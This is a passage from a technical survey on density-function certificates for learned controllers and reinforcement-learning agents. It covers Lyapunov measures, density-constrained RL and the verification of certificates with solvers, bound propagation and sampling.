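u = (x³ − 2x)/5.

The blended policy drives the state away from the target wherever |x| is greater than √2. The first policy alone brings every trajectory that starts with |x| between √2 and 2 to the target. Blending drives all of these trajectories away, because the second policy pushes outwards there more strongly than the first pulls inwards.

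The union result therefore needs an assumption about how each policy behaves outside its own region. It is enough for the divergence and integral conditions to hold on the whole space, but then each controller already converges from almost everywhere and blending adds nothing. Another remedy is to limit where each policy acts. In the example, the weights can be max(ρ₁ − 1, 0) and max(ρ₂ − 1, 0). The second policy then has no effect beyond a distance of 1, and every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 converges.

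### The inverted pendulum

Chaudhary and colleagues report that, on an inverted pendulum, NCDFs achieve larger almost-everywhere regions of attraction than *Neural Lyapunov Control*, and that blending enlarges these regions significantly. They also report that blended controllers outperform methods based on sum-of-squares programming.

A density's region carries a weaker guarantee than a Lyapunov region. It may contain exceptional states, and trajectories may leave it unless a check of its edge has ruled that out. A larger density region is therefore not necessarily better for an engineer who needs the pendulum to stay within certain limits.

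The size of the Lyapunov region also depends on the set-up. The loss in *Neural Lyapunov Control* has an optional term that controls how steeply V rises with distance from the target, and tuning it can change the learned controller considerably. The search region limits the size too, because the sublevel set has to fit inside it. In the pendulum experiments of *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025), the angle and angular velocity range from −4 to 4, the torque is at most 20, and *Neural Lyapunov Control* leaves a ball of radius 0.2 around the target unchecked.

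A box like this may not contain the obstacle that densities are supposed to overcome, because a second rest state is unavoidable only on the full circle of angles. If the motor is stronger than gravity and the policy treats the angle as an ordinary number, the policy can push the pendulum towards the top from everywhere in the box, so no other rest state is necessary. A Lyapunov function can then work just as well in principle, and a larger region for the density would reflect how well each method trains, not a limit of Lyapunov's theory.

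*Neural Lyapunov Control* is also an early method. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) would be a more demanding comparison. It expands the training region in steps to be less conservative than earlier neural Lyapunov controllers.

### Adding a barrier for safety

To prove avoidance by itself, a density has to be zero or negative at unsafe states, as it is for Moyalan and colleagues. Chaudhary and colleagues require ρ to be positive, so their safe version, NCDF-CBF, adds a control barrier function. In the usual form, this is a function h that is negative exactly at the unsafe states, and the policy has to satisfy

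∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −γh.

They extend the training loss to include the barrier. Only h is then used to prove avoidance, and the density is used only to prove convergence. In their experiment, the controller must reach its target without touching an unsafe object, and they present the result as evidence that the method is practical. Proving safety would require an exhaustive check of the barrier inequality, like the one needed for the divergence condition.

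Blending policies preserves the barrier inequality much more easily than it preserves a region of attraction. If two policies satisfy the inequality for the same h, their weighted average at each state does too, whatever the weights, because the inequality is linear in u and contains no derivatives of the policy.

Obstacles make the density condition harder to satisfy. Suppose a bounded region of the plane contains one obstacle, and F points into the region along both the obstacle and the outer edge. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which relates a vector field's rest states to the number of holes in a region, F must then have at least one rest state besides the target, typically a saddle. Since ρ is positive, volume must expand at that saddle, so trajectories must move away from it sideways faster than they approach it. Under the policy u = ∇ρ of Zheng and colleagues, trajectories instead approach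 the saddle behind the disc-shaped obstacle faster than they move away from it. Training can search for a policy that meets the requirement, but the falsifier can keep returning the saddle as a counterexample until such a policy is found.

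## What do densities prove about reinforcement-learning agents?

A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, usually acts in discrete steps. It observes the state, chooses an action and observes the next state. Without randomness, the agent and its environment together form a map T from each state x to the next state T(x). This map has no vector field whose divergence can be computed, so the convergence theorem needs a different inequality.

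### The Lyapunov measure

Vaidya, in *Duality in Stability Theory*, introduced that inequality in 2006. Let μ be a measure, which assigns an amount of substance to every region. It is a Lyapunov measure for a target set A if it is finite outside every neighbourhood of A and

μ(T⁻¹(B)) < μ(B)

for every region B away from A that contains any substance. Here T⁻¹(B) is the set of states outside A that T maps into B, so the left-hand side is the amount that arrives in B after one step. If every region of positive volume contains some substance, almost every trajectory converges to A.

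As in continuous time, one can build such a measure by adding up the substance m released at every step:

μ = m + Pm + P²m + …,

where P is the transfer operator for one step. Take the map T(x) = x/2 on the line segment from 0 to 1, with the target at 0 and one unit of new substance per unit of length at each step. The density is then 1 between ½ and 1, 3 between ¼ and ½, 7 between ⅛ and ¼, and so on. Each step halves lengths and doubles densities, so the substance that arrives between ¼ and ½ has density 2, which is less than 3. The missing unit is the new supply.

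The proof works like Rantzer's when the target A is stable. Vaidya's version also treats the mass of the non-converging states as finite when A is not stable, but that case needs Rantzer's return-time argument.

### Every preimage counts

If μ has a density ρ, the condition at a state x becomes

Σ ρ(y)/|det DT(y)| < ρ(x),

where the sum runs over all preimages of x, meaning all states y with T(y) = x. DT is the matrix of partial derivatives of T, and its determinant is the factor by which T changes a small volume. Trajectories of a smooth differential equation never merge, so each state has at most one preimage under its flow, and for very short steps the condition turns into the divergence condition. A learned map can fold the state space, however, so that several states lead to the same one.

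The tent map shows why the sum must include every preimage. It sends x to 2x if x is at most ½ and to 2 − 2x otherwise, and 0 is a rest state. With ρ = 1, each preimage contributes ½, but every state below 1 has two preimages, so the sum is exactly 1 and the strict inequality fails. This is the correct result, because almost every trajectory keeps moving over the whole interval instead of converging to 0. The one-step constraint that Sahoo and colleagues used for their pushing robots includes only one preimage at a time, so ρ = 1 would satisfy it, with a contribution of ½ against a limit of 1.

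For a learned map, the condition is therefore much harder to check than a divergence. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, with a possibly enormous number of pieces, and any piece may contain a preimage. The determinant also combines all n² partial derivatives, while the divergence adds up only n of them. Such a network can also map a whole region to a single point, which leaves no density. Vaidya's assumptions exclude such maps.

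Vaidya and Mehta's *Lyapunov measure for almost everywhere stability* (2008) avoids the search for preimages by using set-oriented methods, which divide the state space into cells and record what fraction of each cell moves to every other cell. The condition becomes a finite system of linear inequalities. This is an approximation because it treats the substance in each cell as evenly spread. Suppose half of a cell's states stay there forever and the other half leave at once. In the approximation, half of the remaining substance leaves at every step, so it misses the states that stay.

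### What discounting changes

In reinforcement learning, the policy and the environment may both be random, and later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The matching density is the policy's discounted occupancy,

ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

If γ is the probability that a run continues after each step, then ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to s before the run ends. With η as the distribution of initial states, the occupancy satisfies the balance equation

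ρ = η + γPρ.

A visit to s is either a start there or an arrival from the state visited one step earlier.

With γ = 1, the series would be the one for the Lyapunov measure, but with γ < 1 it no longer proves convergence. P does not change the total amount of substance, so the total M satisfies M = 1 + γM, which gives M = 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. For γ = 0.99, the total is 100 whether the agent reaches its goal, drives in circles or stands still. *Duality between density function and value function* (Chen and Ames, 2019) shows that for finitely many states the balance equation has exactly one solution for every policy, so a finite ρ exists whether or not the agent converges.

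On the tent map with evenly spread initial states, for example, the discounted density is 100 everywhere. Without the discount it would grow by 1 at every step and never settle. Discounting works like a leak at every state, so the substance no longer has to reach the target to keep the density finite elsewhere. In continuous time, Chen and Ames's equation for the discounted density is

∇·(ρF) = η − κρ,

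where κ is the discount rate. Its right-hand side is negative wherever the leak exceeds the supply, so ρ violates Rantzer's condition there.

The distribution of the occupancy can still prove bounds on the probability that the agent reaches its goal or enters an unsafe region. If the agent cannot leave its goal after arriving, the goal's share of the total occupancy is a lower bound on the probability of ever arriving, so an occupancy of 90 out of 100 guarantees at least 90%. If an unsafe region has zero occupancy, the probability that the agent visits it is zero. If its occupancy is a small positive number ε, the probability of a visit by step t is at most ε/γᵗ. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.7% at step 100 and exceeds 1 from step 459 onwards. These bounds all require the exact occupancy or a proven bound on it, whereas reinforcement learning normally estimates it from sample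 runs.

### Density and value

The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward from there on. If r(s) is the expected reward for one step under the policy, the total can be computed in two ways. One can weight the value of each initial state by its probability, or weight the reward at each state by its occupancy. The balance equation shows that the results agree:

Σ ηV = Σ (ρ − γPρ)V = Σ ρ(V − γP*V) = Σ ρr,

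where P* averages V over the possible next states. Chen and Ames go further and prove that finding the best value function and finding the best density are dual optimisation problems with the same optimal value. They prove this for finite decision problems and, if both solutions are unique and differentiable, for continuous-time control. In the version in which trajectories end at a goal set, they assume that every state can reach the goal in finite time. Arrival is therefore an assumption of the duality theorem, not something the density proves.

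The density makes it easy to limit how much time a system spends in a region, which is awkward to express through V. Chen and Ames solve an ordinary control problem, compute the resulting density, and add a penalty σ in the danger region wherever the density is above its limit. They then solve the control problem again with the penalty and repeat the process. They compute the density by following trajectories backwards, as Chen, Ahmadi and Ames do in *Optimal Safe Controller Synthesis*, and this requires a model of the system.

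### Density-constrained reinforcement learning

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the model with sample runs. Their agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s) at every state s.

They use the Q function, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Each round of training has three steps.

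1. Train the policy with any standard algorithm, using the adjusted reward r + σ₋ − σ₊.
2. Run the policy and estimate ρ by counting visits, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ.
3. Update the multipliers at every state: σ₊ ← max(0, σ₊ + α(ρ − ρ_max)) and σ₋ ← max(0, σ₋ + α(ρ_min − ρ)), where α is a step size.

This lowers the reward for states whose density is too high and raises it for states whose density is too low. Training stops when ρ is within its limits and each multiplier is zero wherever ρ does not equal the corresponding limit. Qin and colleagues prove that a policy that meets these conditions and is optimal for the adjusted reward is also optimal for the constrained problem.

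The guarantee applies only at that optimum. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations early in training, and the loop may never reach the optimum. Suppose an agent starts at a depot and at every later step parks either at station A, for a reward of 1, or at station B, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the later steps have a total occupancy of 9. If the limit at A is 4.5, tossing a fair coin at each step is optimal. But the policy that maximizes the adjusted reward always parks at A if the multiplier σ₊ there is below 1, and always at B if it is above 1. With α = 1/15, the multiplier climbs to 1.2 and then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2, so the policy keeps switching stations. Picking one of these two policies at random for each run would give the right average occupancy, but neither policy solves the problem by itself, because always parking at A exceeds the limit and always parking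 at B earns no reward.

The convergence theorem in the paper rules out this behaviour by assuming that the objective is strongly convex. Expected reward is linear in ρ, so the objective needs an extra term to satisfy this assumption. When policy updates are imperfect, the theorem bounds the errors in the multipliers and the dual objective, but it does not directly bound how far the density exceeds its limits.

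In one experiment, delivery vans must visit every service point in a city with at least a given frequency while driving as little as possible. Qin and colleagues compared their multiplier updates with a random search over multipliers. With 10 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, their method took 1.35 seconds and the random search took 164 seconds. With 100 points and a minimum of 0.5, their method took 154 seconds, while the random search found no valid policy within its 600-second limit.

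The distances suggest that a valid policy is not always the best one. For 10 points, the average distance was 2.91 with a minimum density of 0.1 and 2.66 with the stricter minimum of 0.3. If both runs used the same road network, the policy found with the 0.1 minimum was not optimal, because any policy that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one.

In a larger test, electric vehicles drove through a model of Manhattan with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The learned policy kept the density at the stations below the set limits, while three methods that constrain only a total cost exceeded them. Each run contained a single vehicle, and Qin and colleagues added up 2,000 runs to represent a fleet. A limit on this sum caps average use over time but does not prevent many vehicles from arriving at the same station at once.

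### Predicting where an agent will be

Other researchers train networks to predict the probability density of the state at a given time. *Density Propagation with Characteristics-based Deep Learning* (2019) does this for one fixed initial distribution. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, separate the initial distribution from the dynamics. Without a supply of new states, the density along a trajectory is the initial density multiplied by

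exp(−∫₀ᵗ ∇·F ds).

The network takes an initial state and a time, and predicts both the later state and this factor. The factor does not depend on the initial distribution, so the same network works for any initial distribution.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on ten systems with 2 to 16 state variables. For those with seven or more, its error was 30% to 99.9% lower than that of kernel density estimation, which smooths a set of samples. But controllers that converge to a target are a demanding case. For F(x) = −x in five dimensions, the density along every trajectory grows by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, in ten time units. According to the 2019 paper, its method may suit densities whose magnitude does not vary too drastically over time.

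Meng and colleagues estimate the probability of a collision by dividing the initial states into cells on which the network is linear. They bound the predicted density on each cell and multiply the bounds by a volume. But their printed formula evaluates the initial density only at each cell's centre, so it gives true bounds only if that density is constant across the cell. It also multiplies the later density by the cell's initial volume instead of its volume after the cell has moved. For F(x) = −x and a uniform start on the unit segment, the printed formula gives an impossible probability of 2.7 after one time unit.

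Even correct bounds would apply to the network's predictions, not to the system itself. Meng and colleagues prove that the predictions become arbitrarily accurate with enough training data, but they give no error bound for a particular trained network. In one example, a robot has to pass an obstacle. As its initial position and velocity become more certain, the estimated collision probability falls from about 4% to 3.5 in a million. The 2,000 validation trajectories could hardly confirm the second figure, because at that rate 2,000 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including a collision. They could compute bounds for only four of the ten systems, the largest with five state variables. If the training data come from a simulator, its own errors also matter. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh treat this problem statistically in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical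 Systems under Distribution Shift*.

Planners can use these predictions even without a guarantee. *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States* (Meng, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) combined them with model predictive control. *Density Planner* (Lützow, Meng and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a car's reference path by gradient descent to reduce the estimated collision risk. It assumes that the initial distribution is known and that another program supplies a map of where obstacles will probably be at each time. It treats the car as a point and multiplies the probability that it is in a map cell by the probability that an obstacle is there, which is correct only if the two are independent.

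On recorded traffic at German intersections, the density planner failed in 20% of 30 scenarios, compared with 53% and 60% for two predictive controllers. An "oracle" that knew the exact initial state failed in 37%, so its optimiser evidently did not always find the best path. In the 50 artificial scenarios, a run counted as a success if it ended within 4.5 metres of the goal and its collision cost stayed below a threshold. A success could therefore still carry some risk of collision, and Lützow and colleagues call the resulting paths "probably safe". The planner's average collision risk in these artificial scenarios was higher than its competitors'.

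### Staying close to the training data

*Lyapunov Density Models* addresses a different problem. A learned model can be badly wrong in situations that are rare in its training data, and a planner may exploit these errors. Here P(s, a) stands for the density of state-action pairs in the training data, so a high value means a familiar situation. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G with two properties:

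- G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a) for every state and action,
- after any action a in state s, the next state s′ offers some action a′ with G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).

An agent that starts with G ≤ −log c can therefore choose its actions so that G never rises, which keeps P at c or above forever. The least restrictive such function, if it is continuous, gives the largest value of −log P that the agent will encounter if it chooses every action after the first to keep that maximum as low as possible.

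A limit on P alone applies only to the next action. Suppose one action has a data density of 0.3 but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of 0.2 and leads only to similarly familiar situations. A planner that requires P ≥ 0.1 for its next action accepts both. G is at least 4.6 for the first action and 1.6 for the second, so the limit G ≤ −log 0.1, or about 2.3, excludes only the first.

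The result guarantees that the agent stays in states similar to those in the data. It does not require the agent to reach a target, so an agent that circles forever through familiar states satisfies it. It also does not prove safety, because the data may contain accidents. Staying close to the data does not guarantee an accurate model either, as the paper acknowledges. In its experiment with a one-legged hopping robot, a loose limit let the robot fall over, a moderate one let it reach the goal, and a strict one made it stand still.

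Training introduces further errors, and discounting also weakens the guarantee here. Even with no other training error, the discounted version guarantees only that log P is at least γ⁻ᵗ log c after t steps. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum density is about 0.002 after 100 steps and 10⁻¹⁵² after 500. The undiscounted version avoids this decay but needs an extra assumption about the system's long-run behaviour.

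*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) adapts the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. It replaces the data density with an estimate of the policy's own discounted occupancy. Before the agent acts, a trained transformer generates several imagined trajectories, compares their least familiar steps, and keeps the trajectory whose step is most familiar. It then generates more trajectories, using part of that one as a prompt, and selects the one on which G most often fails to rise. The agent acts in the real environment with a segment of this last trajectory as its prompt, so the network's weights never change.

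Han and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in which simulated robots must avoid hazards. For a transformer trained with cost information, the average cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, where the limit is 1, and the average reward barely changed. The agent exceeded the limit on three tasks, down from nine. In the same comparison, density-constrained reinforcement learning had a lower average cost, 0.737, but its average reward was 0.098, a quarter of the prompted transformer's.

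The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Han and colleagues argue that keeping the occupancy above a threshold keeps total costs within their limit. But an agent that stays in a hazard forever has a very high occupancy there and the highest possible cost. Familiar states are safe in their experiments because the demonstrations mostly avoid hazards, and Han and colleagues note that any guarantee depends on what the dataset covers.

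They also prove a bound on the probability that the selected trajectory leaves the familiar region, and state that it tends to zero as the agent imagines more trajectories. That trajectory comes from the learned model, so the bound does not apply to what happens in the environment. On one navigation task, increasing the number of imagined trajectories from 5 to 100 raised the agent's actual cost.

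## What does it take to verify a learned density certificate?

A learned density certificate must satisfy its inequalities throughout a continuous region. Sample runs, which supply most of the evidence about reinforcement-learning agents, cannot show this, and checking it can take a lot of computation. In complexity theory, a certificate is evidence that a computer can check quickly, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that control certificates need not be quick to check.

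### The proof obligations

Suppose we have a density ρ for the closed-loop system F = f + gπ and want to use it to prove that almost every trajectory in some region converges to the target. The proof has to establish seven things.

1. **Sign:** ρ is positive in the region.
2. **Integrability:** ρ|F|/|x| has a finite integral far from the target. This matters if the region is the whole space.
3. **Divergence:** ∇·(ρF) > 0 at almost every state outside the target.
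4. **Edge:** if the region is bounded, no trajectory leaves it.
5. **Target:** the target is a rest state, and trajectories that get close to it converge.
6. **Smoothness:** F and ρ are regular enough for the theorem to apply.
7. **Model:** f and g describe the real system, up to an error that the proof allows for.

A computer can check the sign, divergence and edge conditions on a bounded region. Integrability depends on states arbitrarily far away, so it needs an argument on paper, such as the one Chaudhary and colleagues give for their exponential densities.

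Trajectories stay inside a superlevel set {ρ ≥ c} if ∇ρ·F > 0 at its edge. The inequality should be strict, because trajectories can leave when only ∇ρ·F ≥ 0 holds. For example, suppose every state on a line moves left at speed 1, and ρ = c + x³ near zero. The region ρ ≥ c then ends at x = 0, where the gradient of ρ is zero, so ∇ρ·F ≥ 0 holds at the edge even though trajectories leave. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a nonzero gradient at the edge.

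### The policy's Jacobian

For a single control input, the divergence condition expands to

∇ρ·(f + gπ) + ρ(∇·f + π∇·g + ∇π·g) > 0.

Only the first term of the density condition has a counterpart in a Lyapunov check. The density condition also contains ∇π·g, so a verifier has to bound entries of the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

For the pendulum, ∇π·g is ∂π/∂ω. If the policy has two hidden layers of twenty units, as SciML's does, the chain rule gives

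∂π/∂ω = Σᵢⱼ vᵢ sᵢ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ wⱼ.

The weights v, W and w are fixed, but the slopes rⱼ and sᵢ of the units in the two layers change with the state. Each of the sum's 400 terms contains a product of two of these slopes. In *Two-Stage Learning*, Li and colleagues describe such products as a big challenge for verifiers even in Lyapunov conditions, because linear functions approximate a product poorly over a large box.

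Contraction certificates face the same difficulty. They prove that neighbouring trajectories approach each other, and their conditions contain the whole Jacobian of F. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) bounds a matrix over an entire box and then checks 2ⁿ corner cases, or 32 for n = 5. The density condition involves a single number at each state, so it needs no such corner cases.

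The verifier also has to use the policy that the machine runs. If a motor has a torque limit, for example, the program clips the network's output. Where the limit applies, ∂π/∂ω is zero and the pendulum's divergence returns to −1, regardless of the unclipped network's derivative.

### Kinks and jumps

A policy with rectified linear units (ReLUs) has kinks that violate the smoothness assumption in Rantzer's theorem, but the convergence argument still works. F is Lipschitz on bounded regions, the kinks have zero volume, and the flow maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. Liouville's formula therefore holds with the derivatives away from the kinks. It also holds if ρ has kinks, because ρF remains continuous.

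The theorem can fail when the policy itself has jumps, as a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions does. Let ẋ = u, with u = 1 below x = 1 and u = −1 above it. For ρ = e^(−(x−1)²), the production is 2|x − 1|ρ, which is positive everywhere except at x = 1. Yet every trajectory ends at x = 1, wherever the target is. All the substance disappears at the jump, and the condition doesn't cover that point because it only has to hold almost everywhere.

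Kinks can also make a true inequality hard to check. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is always 1. But on any interval around zero, a program that bounds the slope of each term separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for each, and so 0 to 2 for the total. Shortening the interval does not help. The program has to handle x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, a technique called activation branching. Smooth units such as tanh avoid the problem.

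### Why a finite density fails near the target

As the exponential densities showed, a finite positive ρ has negative production at and around a target where the flow contracts volume. By the divergence theorem, the total production in a region equals the net outflow through its edge. For a small region around the target whose edge the flow crosses inwards everywhere, this outflow is negative for any finite positive ρ. Training can therefore change where in the region production is negative, but it cannot remove the violation.

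One remedy is to use a density that is infinite at the target, as in Rantzer's theorem. The density can be a quotient, as in the polynomial searches, with a network as the numerator and a fixed denominator that is zero only at the target. Multiplying out the denominator makes the divergence condition finite, but its left-hand side then tends to zero at the target, so a numerical check has no margin there. One has to first divide the left-hand side by a suitable power of |x| and then bound the result near the target.

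The other remedy is to exclude a neighbourhood of the target and prove convergence inside it separately. The density then has to prove only that almost every trajectory enters the neighbourhood. For the pendulum, let φ be the angle from upright and suppose that the policy near the top is τ = −2φ. Then

φ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = sin φ − ω − 2φ.

Let V = 1.5φ² + φω + ω² and |x|² = φ² + ω². If sin φ were exactly φ, V would fall at the rate |x|². The difference between φ and sin φ is at most |φ|³/6 and changes this rate by at most (√5/6)|x|⁴, so V decreases within a disc of radius about 1.63 around the top. The set V ≤ 1.85 lies inside that disc and contains the disc of radius 1, so a density can leave out the smaller disc. For a learned policy, the error term must also cover the difference between the network and its linear approximation.

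Li and colleagues exclude the set V ≤ c₁, where V is their Lyapunov function, instead of the rectangle excluded in earlier work. If V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and no trajectory leaves through the sides of the search box, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the excluded set in finite time and stays there. This proves that the system stays near the target, which may be enough in practice, but not that it converges to the target.

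They also report that *Neural Lyapunov Control* and a later method do not ensure that the policy outputs the right input at the target. The target is then not a rest state, and the convergence guarantee is unsound. SciML's pendulum controller has the same kind of offset. Subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct input fixes this before training starts.

### Satisfiability solvers

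A satisfiability solver such as dReal, which is used as the falsifier when training neural densities, searches for a state that violates the conditions. It starts with a box around the region and computes, for each expression in the conditions, an interval containing every value the expression can take in the box. If these intervals rule out a violation, the solver discards the box. Otherwise it trims away parts that cannot contain a violation, or splits the box in two, and then checks what remains.

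If no boxes remain, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver stops at a tiny box, which may be a false alarm caused by the solver's numerical tolerance. Such false alarms are another reason to exclude a neighbourhood of the target. If an expression tends to zero there, the solver will keep returning states close to the target even if the strict inequality is true.

The solver accepts sines, exponentials and networks with smooth units, but it can be slow. For Lyapunov conditions on systems with two state variables, Li and colleagues measured run times from about two minutes to almost eleven hours. Their extension of the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds on the same problems, partly because it adjusts the levels c₁ and c₂ as it runs. When it finds a counterexample near one of these levels, it moves the level past that state and keeps the boxes it has already verified.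 A density check would also have to handle the policy's Jacobian.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN calculates with straight lines and planes that lie below or above the expression. Li and colleagues' tutorial describes the procedure.

1. Write the whole expression as a graph of elementary operations. For derivatives, the program adds nodes that carry out the chain rule.
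2. On a given box, enclose each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. A ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 3, for instance, is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1). Similar planes enclose a product of two variables.
3. Work backwards from the output to the state, substituting these linear functions. The result is one linear function of the state that lies below the whole expression.
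4. Compute its minimum over the box. If it is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. If not, split the box and repeat.

Steps 1 to 3 are bound propagation, and the splitting in step 4 is branch and bound. Linear bounds account for repeated occurrences of the same variable, which interval arithmetic treats as independent. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, while linear bounds give exactly 0.

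Before attempting a proof, the program looks for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, since finding one would make the attempt pointless. When it has to split a box, it usually splits along the variable with the largest product of coefficient and range. It can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

The verifier accepts only boxes, so one has to rewrite conditions on other regions. For a superlevel set without a ball of radius r around the target, the requirement becomes

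∇·(ρF) > 0, or ρ < c, or |x| < r.

A box is finished once one of the three alternatives holds throughout it. If the superlevel set reaches a side of the search box, a separate check must show that the vector field doesn't point outwards there.

The bounds are also differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can raise the lower bound directly. The tutorial reports that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, this training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

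### A check by hand

The system F(x) = −tanh x on the line, with ρ = x⁻⁴, is small enough to verify by hand. Its production is

x⁻⁴(4 tanh(x)/x − 1/cosh²x),

so only the sign of the bracket matters. It has the same value at x and −x, so positive x is enough.

On an interval from a to b, tanh x is at least tanh a, x is at most b, and 1/cosh²x is at most 1/cosh²a, so the bracket is at least 4 tanh(a)/b − 1/cosh²a.

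| Interval | Lower bound on 4 tanh(x)/x | Upper bound on 1/cosh²x | Lower bound on the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The check on the whole interval is inconclusive because the bound combines the smallest numerator with the largest denominator, which occur at different states. The true minimum is about 1.86. After two cuts, the bound on every piece is positive, which proves the inequality from 0.1 to 2.

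The bound on 4 tanh(x)/x is useless when a = 0, so no finite number of such intervals reaches zero. The bracket tends to 4 − 1 = 3 as x approaches 0, and a Taylor bound covers the values nearby. Since tanh x ≥ x − x³/3, the bracket is at least 3 − 4x²/3, which is above 2.98 up to x = 0.1.

The number of intervals needed depends strongly on the choice of density. With ρ = 1/|x|, the bracket becomes tanh(x)/x − 1/cosh²x, which is also positive everywhere except at zero, but is only about 2x²/3 near zero. An interval that starts at 0.01 can then be at most about 0.0000007 long, and covering the range from 0.01 to 2 takes roughly 7,500 intervals, compared with four for ρ = x⁻⁴.

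Kong and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their stochastic certificates. If the inequalities all hold strictly on a closed, bounded set, they all hold by some positive margin, and every cell of a fine enough partition passes verification. The theorem does not specify how fine the partition must be, and a small margin can require too many cells to check in practice.

### What samples can prove

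Random simulations can give a statistical guarantee. If a fraction p of runs fails, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 10,000, this is below one in a million when p exceeds about 0.14%, so after 10,000 successful runs we can say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most about 0.14% of runs fail. The initial states must come from the same distribution as in actual use, and each run must be long enough to tell success from failure.

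Clean samples of the divergence inequality bound only the volume where the inequality fails, which can be tiny even if most trajectories go to the wrong place. Consider

F(x) = x(1 − x)(x − 0.1)

on the interval from 0 to 1, with the target at 0. Trajectories that start below 0.1 reach the target, and the other 90% converge to 1. Now take

ρ = 1/(x(1 − x + η)) with η = 10⁻¹².

This density is positive, and infinite only at the target. Its production is negative only within about one millionth of x = 1. There is therefore about a 99% chance that ten thousand uniform samples all satisfy the inequality, even though the controller fails from 90% of initial states. Simulating even a few trajectories would reveal the problem. Branch and bound would also fail to verify any interval that contains x = 1.

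A controller may also work well even when its certificate is wrong. Li and colleagues trained cart-pole controllers using only the first stage of their method. Every controller passed the test on random trajectories, but gradient searches found violations of the Lyapunov conditions every time.

Checking a density condition on a grid can prove it if there is a bound on how quickly the expression can change between grid points. That bound involves the policy's second derivatives, and no such bound exists across the kinks of a ReLU policy. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

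*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses whole trajectories as samples. It covers systems that move in discrete steps over a fixed horizon of T steps, and it needs no equations for their dynamics. For reaching a goal, the certificate V must be at most zero at every initial state and can fall below −δ only inside the goal. At every step along each trajectory, V must decrease by more than 1/T of the largest drop it may need to reach −δ, so the trajectory enters the goal within T steps.

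Since training adapts V to the sampled trajectories, the simple formula for clean runs no longer applies. Rickard and colleagues instead count how many trajectories determine the trained certificate, meaning that training on those alone would give the same result. Suppose this number is fixed in advance at 10 out of 10,000. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose the ten, and the other 9,990 serve as a test. Allowing for all these choices raises the bound from 0.14% to about 0.9%, at the same confidence. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper version of this argument that lets the number come from the training run itself.

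Their guarantee is about the next random trajectory, so it allows some failures. It scales better than bounds based on sampled states, which they note can require exponentially more samples as the dimension grows. But it does not apply directly to densities, because a single trajectory shows how the state changes but not how a small volume around it changes. Estimating the divergence would require several neighbouring trajectories or a simulator that provides derivatives.

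### Monitoring and repair at run time

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) also treats the dynamics as unknown. A monitor checks a policy and its certificate together, and records states where either the desired property or a certificate condition fails. A learner adds these states to the training data and retrains both networks. This repeats until the monitor finds no more violations.

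Monitoring the certificate gives earlier warnings. A finite run can show that a Lyapunov function has increased, although it cannot show that the system will never converge. For barrier functions, the monitor estimates the rate of change from two successive observations, with an error proportional to the time between them. A second monitor estimates the time until a violation and warns if it is too short. Yu and colleagues improved the safety of policies on two control tasks, but they state that correctness cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions about the dynamics.

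A monitor for a density would have to check

d(log ρ)/dt + ∇·F > 0.

The density ρ is allowed to fall where volume expands, so a monitor can't check the certificate by observing ρ alone. It can calculate the policy's derivatives from the network's weights, but it also needs g and the divergence of f.

Safety filters, like retraining, change F. According to Wang and colleagues, a safety filter overrides the task controller only when its next action would threaten safety. Some filters switch abruptly to a backup policy, which can make the system chatter at the boundary between the two policies. F jumps at this boundary, and such a jump can absorb all the substance unnoticed. A density proof therefore has to cover the controller and filter together.

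### When the model is wrong

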